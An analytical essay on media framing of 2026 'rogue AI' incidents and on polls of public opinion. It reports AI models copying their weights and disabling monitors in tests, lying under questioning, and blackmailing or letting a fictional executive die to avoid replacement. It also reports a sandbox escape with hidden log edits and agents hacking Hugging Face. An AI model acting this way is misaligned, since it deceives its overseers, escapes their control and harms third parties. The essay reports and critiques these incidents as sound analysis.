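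Few readers will understand "rogue" in Hobbhahn's narrow sense, and headlines rarely have room to explain it. The magazine that reported this disagreement later covered AISI's test under the headline *AI agents went rogue again*. The security expert Bruce Schneier prefers the term "genie behavior" (*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, 2026). That term doesn't suggest rebellion, but the genie in the stories follows the exact wording of a wish, and OpenAI's agents violated the wording of their instructions as well as the intent.

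"Out of control" describes the people responsible for a machine as much as the machine itself. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport quotes the technology reporter Sam Schechner, who called the Hugging Face intrusion "a loss-of-control scenario". The intrusion fits the wording of the EU's code but counts only as a deviation on Apollo's scale. "Unsupervised" would be more accurate, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know that it needed to. That word would also direct readers' attention to the company.

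### Four stories and the documents behind them

In December 2024, OpenAI published safety results for its model o1 that included tests by Apollo Research. Apollo gave o1 a goal and told it to achieve that goal at all costs. The model then came across planted memos about a newer model that would replace it, and files that seemed to be its own weights. In 2% of runs, it tried to copy those files to another server. The weights were fake, so nothing could have leaked. In a related test, o1 tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism in 5% of runs. When Apollo questioned o1 about its scheming, the model kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers.

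TechCrunch's headline was "OpenAI's o1 model sure tries to deceive humans a lot". That is a fair summary of o1's denials but not of its attempts to copy itself, which happened in about one in 50 runs. Anyone told that o1 tried to copy itself will misjudge the danger unless they also know that it rarely did so, that it had been instructed to succeed at all costs, and that the files were fake. Still, the coverage was right to treat the behavior as news, because Apollo had not told the model to copy anything or to lie about it.

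The 2025 blackmail experiments used a fictional company and executive. In a related experiment, the executive was trapped in a server room and the model could cancel the alert that would have brought help. Anthropic itself called the set-up extremely contrived. Fortune (2026) summarized the experiment by writing that AI systems "were willing to kill to survive in testing". Fortune made clear that this happened in testing, but the phrase "to survive" treats the motive as settled when researchers were still arguing about it.

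Sceptics simplify the experiments too. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, written with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) refers to an Anthropic model that "blackmailed an employee", but the employee was fictional.

An April 2026 news story about Claude Mythos Preview's sandbox test put the emphasis in the wrong place. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) opens by reporting that the model got out and reached the internet "without authorisation", then mentions in the second paragraph that the test instructed it to attempt an escape. After getting out, the model also published details of its actions on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. In another case, it exploited a permissions flaw to edit restricted files and kept the changes out of the system's logs.

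Those unrequested actions are much better evidence of a problem than the escape, but the headline is about the escape. The article reports the actions and says they came from earlier versions with fewer safeguards. It is less clear about why Anthropic restricted access to the model, citing reckless behaviour as a key reason in one place and the danger of misuse in another.

Specialists can also leave out the instruction. Verma and Tkeshelashvili describe the escape and the publicity that followed without mentioning it. They also criticise Anthropic for humanising its software. Anthropic had compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. They object that this makes the risk sound like a matter of trust between people who chose an adventure. They would instead compare the model to an aircraft engine, with the public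 as passengers.

Some coverage of the Hugging Face intrusion exaggerated the agents' independence, and some made them seem more innocent than they were. PBS ran a headline describing agents hacking "without any input from humans", although people had chosen the task, written the instructions and switched off the filters. PBS explains in the article itself that some of the incidents happened in tests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, used the subheading "The AI didn't know it was hacking", but at least some agents did know. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, quotes an agent that described the work in its reasoning as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and continued, "We should not."

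Forlini was writing on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI's technical report, and could fairly repeat that the agents had shown no malice. But an agent can lack malice and still know what it is doing. The article also reports, citing Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, that the intruder issued every destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result.

Some errors began in the primary documents. Early reports said that the agents had also broken into the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face then revised its post to clear Modal, and Forlini reported the change. The most important omission from the July coverage was the June 27 alert, which reporters could not have known about because OpenAI had not yet disclosed it. Forlini did list when OpenAI realised it was responsible among the open questions.

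News reports can also get numbers wrong. Defense One (2026) wrote that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 19 of AISI's 122 tests. AISI had counted 19 such actions in 10 tests, so the mistake nearly doubles the share of tests, from 8% to 16%.

### Does "rogue" excuse the company?

Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, argues that words like "rogue" are convenient for AI companies, because if the public thinks of agents as autonomous, "human responsibility for what is being built dissipates". He uses the AI researcher Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering" to describe how designers, deployers and customers can each blame somebody else. The Financial Times argued that the truth was worse than the word "rogue" suggests.

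The Hugging Face case supports this criticism. OpenAI had given agents impossible tasks, left its monitors off and received a warning, so it could not blame bad luck even in part, as it could have if a machine had rebelled without warning. Newport writes that the company reportedly let the system run for days "without anyone bothering to check". This description is too lenient in one respect, because in June somebody did check and advised against stopping.

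In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a security expert compares the agents to a dog sent to fetch a ball after its owner has left the garden gate open. A dog that finds a ball in the park has not gone rogue. The comparison fits Anthropic's incidents, in which the agents had been left a way out of the test environment, but not OpenAI's, in which the agents got around the barriers meant to contain them.

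Some critics go too far and claim that the agents only obeyed. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist whom Ahmed quotes, said in early August that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That is hard to maintain after Anthropic's later experiments, in which Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack about as often when the evidence made it more likely to recognise that the target might be real. No one at AISI had told an agent to invent people and pressure a stranger, either.

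Woodward and Rogoyski, in *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, make a better version of the argument. They object to Anthropic's phrase "motivated reasoning" and to its calling a model "willing" to do harm, because both terms imply intent. They would rather look at the training. Anthropic had built practice environments faster than it could vet them, and more than 10% turned out to be flawed. In their view, the model did what this training had optimised it to do.

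That is a good reason to hold the company responsible, but words like "belief" are still necessary. Anthropic's researchers needed them to tell an honest mistake from a convenient one. "Willing" is harmless if it means that the model goes ahead in a measured share of runs. Anthropic's later assessment uses the term "biased reasoning", which at least describes an error without assuming a motive.

Archer rejects the idea of rogue AI altogether. He argues that a truly general intelligence would step back and question an absurd command, so a system that pursues one blindly has shown the limits of its intelligence rather than a will of its own. Yet a few agents did step back, including the one that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that break into a company's servers can also do the same damage whether or not they are generally intelligent.

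### Do companies gain from frightening stories?

Newport thinks AI companies benefit from this coverage because "it's good business to keep us scared instead of angry". He blames the decision to build harnesses that carry out whatever plan a language model produces, since such a plan can be plausible without being acceptable. Presenting the results as signs of a machine mind makes the product look powerful and its makers look less careless. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the 2026 incidents were publicity stunts.

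The order of events contradicts the stunt theory, because Hugging Face detected the attack, disclosed it publicly and called in law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. AISI is a government body with no model to sell. Ball's claim is also historically doubtful, because Omohundro published the argument about power-seeking machines in 2008 and Bostrom did in 2012, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

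The weaker claim, that companies benefit from such stories once they are out, is harder to test. Newport points out that the AI companies were hoping to launch record-breaking share sales, and a model that can break into a well-defended company is evidently capable. But the same stories also led to a halt in OpenAI's training and a senator's letter to Meta. Even if companies have an incentive to frighten people, it may not explain any particular disclosure.

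### Did the companies understate what happened?

This criticism is the best supported, because the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both later corrected initial statements that had made the events look milder than they were. Anthropic now accepts that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had said, and adds that nothing in its pre-release tests had indicated misalignment this severe.

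Neither revision shows that Anthropic meant to mislead. The company says it was trying to disclose quickly, and taking longer to write a thorough first statement would also have had drawbacks. But reporters who followed the first statements closely were bound to repeat the errors in them.

Anthropic's error also complicates the complaint about human-like language, because treating software as a person can make its actions seem innocent as well as malicious. The company had taken a model's account of its own beliefs at face value, as one might with an honest colleague, and this made the break-ins look like innocent mistakes.

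### Experiments on wording

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2024) built a measure of human-like language called AnthroScore. It hides the word for the AI system in a sentence and uses a language model to estimate which pronouns would fit the gap:

score = ln(probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

A score of 0 means that human and nonhuman pronouns are equally likely to replace the system's name in the sentence. If human pronouns are three times as likely, the score is about 1.1. Cheng and colleagues found that language describing systems as human increased in research papers over 15 years, and that news headlines contained more of it than the papers they covered.

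AnthroScore does not measure the effect on readers. Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2020) tested one such effect using AI-generated art. Participants who read a description of the system as an agent divided responsibility among the people involved differently from those who read a description of it as a tool. This gives some support to Ahmed's worry that wording can shift blame. It is unclear how far the finding applies beyond art to a break-in, where there is a victim and possibly a crime.

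A separate worry is that stories about extinction distract people from harms that AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (PNAS, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

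That is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. But the participants saw only a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards. The experiments also did not measure competition for front-page space or parliamentary time, and fitting two issues into either is harder than worrying about both.

### Polls before and after July 2026

The clearest comparison is between two polls that used the same question. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) covered the first in March, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the second, from September. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll taken before the intrusions became public. The fieldwork for Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* began before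 OpenAI's announcement of July 21 and ended after it. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) compares August with September, and Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an October poll.

| Poll | When | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | March, then September | US adults | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 55%, then 53% |
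| Reuters | August, then September | US adults (1,277 in September) | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36%, then 39% |
| Jain | May 29 to June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University | September | US adults | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Rutgers University | July 5 to August 1 | 5,154 US adults | AI should be strictly regulated | 62% of Democrats, 57% of Republicans |
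| Ortutay and Sanders | October | US adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

General worry about AI barely changed over the summer. If both Quinnipiac polls had a margin of error of about 3 points, the margin for the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so a true rise of more than about 2 points is unlikely. By the same calculation, the 3-point increase in the Reuters poll could be chance, despite the headline about a new high. The large change came earlier. Bloomberg reports that the share expecting more harm than good rose 11 points in the year to March, when Americans' growing fears were about jobs and education.

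Jain's 27% and Quinnipiac's 73% do not show that fear of extinction nearly tripled, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster can truthfully be concerned about it and also call it unlikely. Wording matters for milder questions too. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys and shows that many people take a middle answer when they can. In the Pew Research Center survey, 37% did so, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. All five surveys still found more negative views than positive ones.

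After two months of stories about rogue agents, the public was still more worried about people using AI to do harm. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about that and 33% about autonomous agents. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that most Americans worried about agents acting by themselves.

Repeating an earlier survey may provide a better test. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, the second of which ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI's announcement. Asking the same questions again would show how the answers had changed since then, but not whether the intrusions or other news caused the change.

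People can worry about AI without giving it much attention. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters placed AI among their top two issues, and a quarter thought extinction likely but did not rank AI there. Jain's title says these people "don't care", which is unfair to anyone who cares about AI but has more pressing concerns, such as rent or a sick parent. Journalists also gave the risk little attention. *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes a meeting in May at which Nate Soares wondered why so few reporters covered it. The journalist he met still chose other subjects until the summer. By September, 69% of respondents in the Reuters poll said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development. That suggests wide attention, but a single poll can't show how much it had grown.

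People's confidence in their understanding of AI has grown faster than their understanding. In the Rutgers survey, 59% of people said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average, about what guessing would produce. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but they scored 49%. A pollster could find out what the news coverage taught people by asking whether the agents at Hugging Face had been taking a test, or whether their operator could have switched them off.

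Support for regulation was high throughout. The Rutgers survey was more than half finished before OpenAI's announcement. In September, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The Rutgers and Quinnipiac questions are too different to show a rise, and "safety standards" are hard to oppose in the abstract. When Reuters asked people to choose between developing AI safely and keeping a lead over other countries, 73% chose safe development and 23% chose the lead.

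The public does not seem to have excused the companies. In the Reuters poll, 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and in Quinnipiac's, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Newport's fear that people would be scared instead of angry looks mistaken, since many appear to be both. Only an experiment could show whether they would be angrier if the headlines had said "unsupervised" instead of "rogue".
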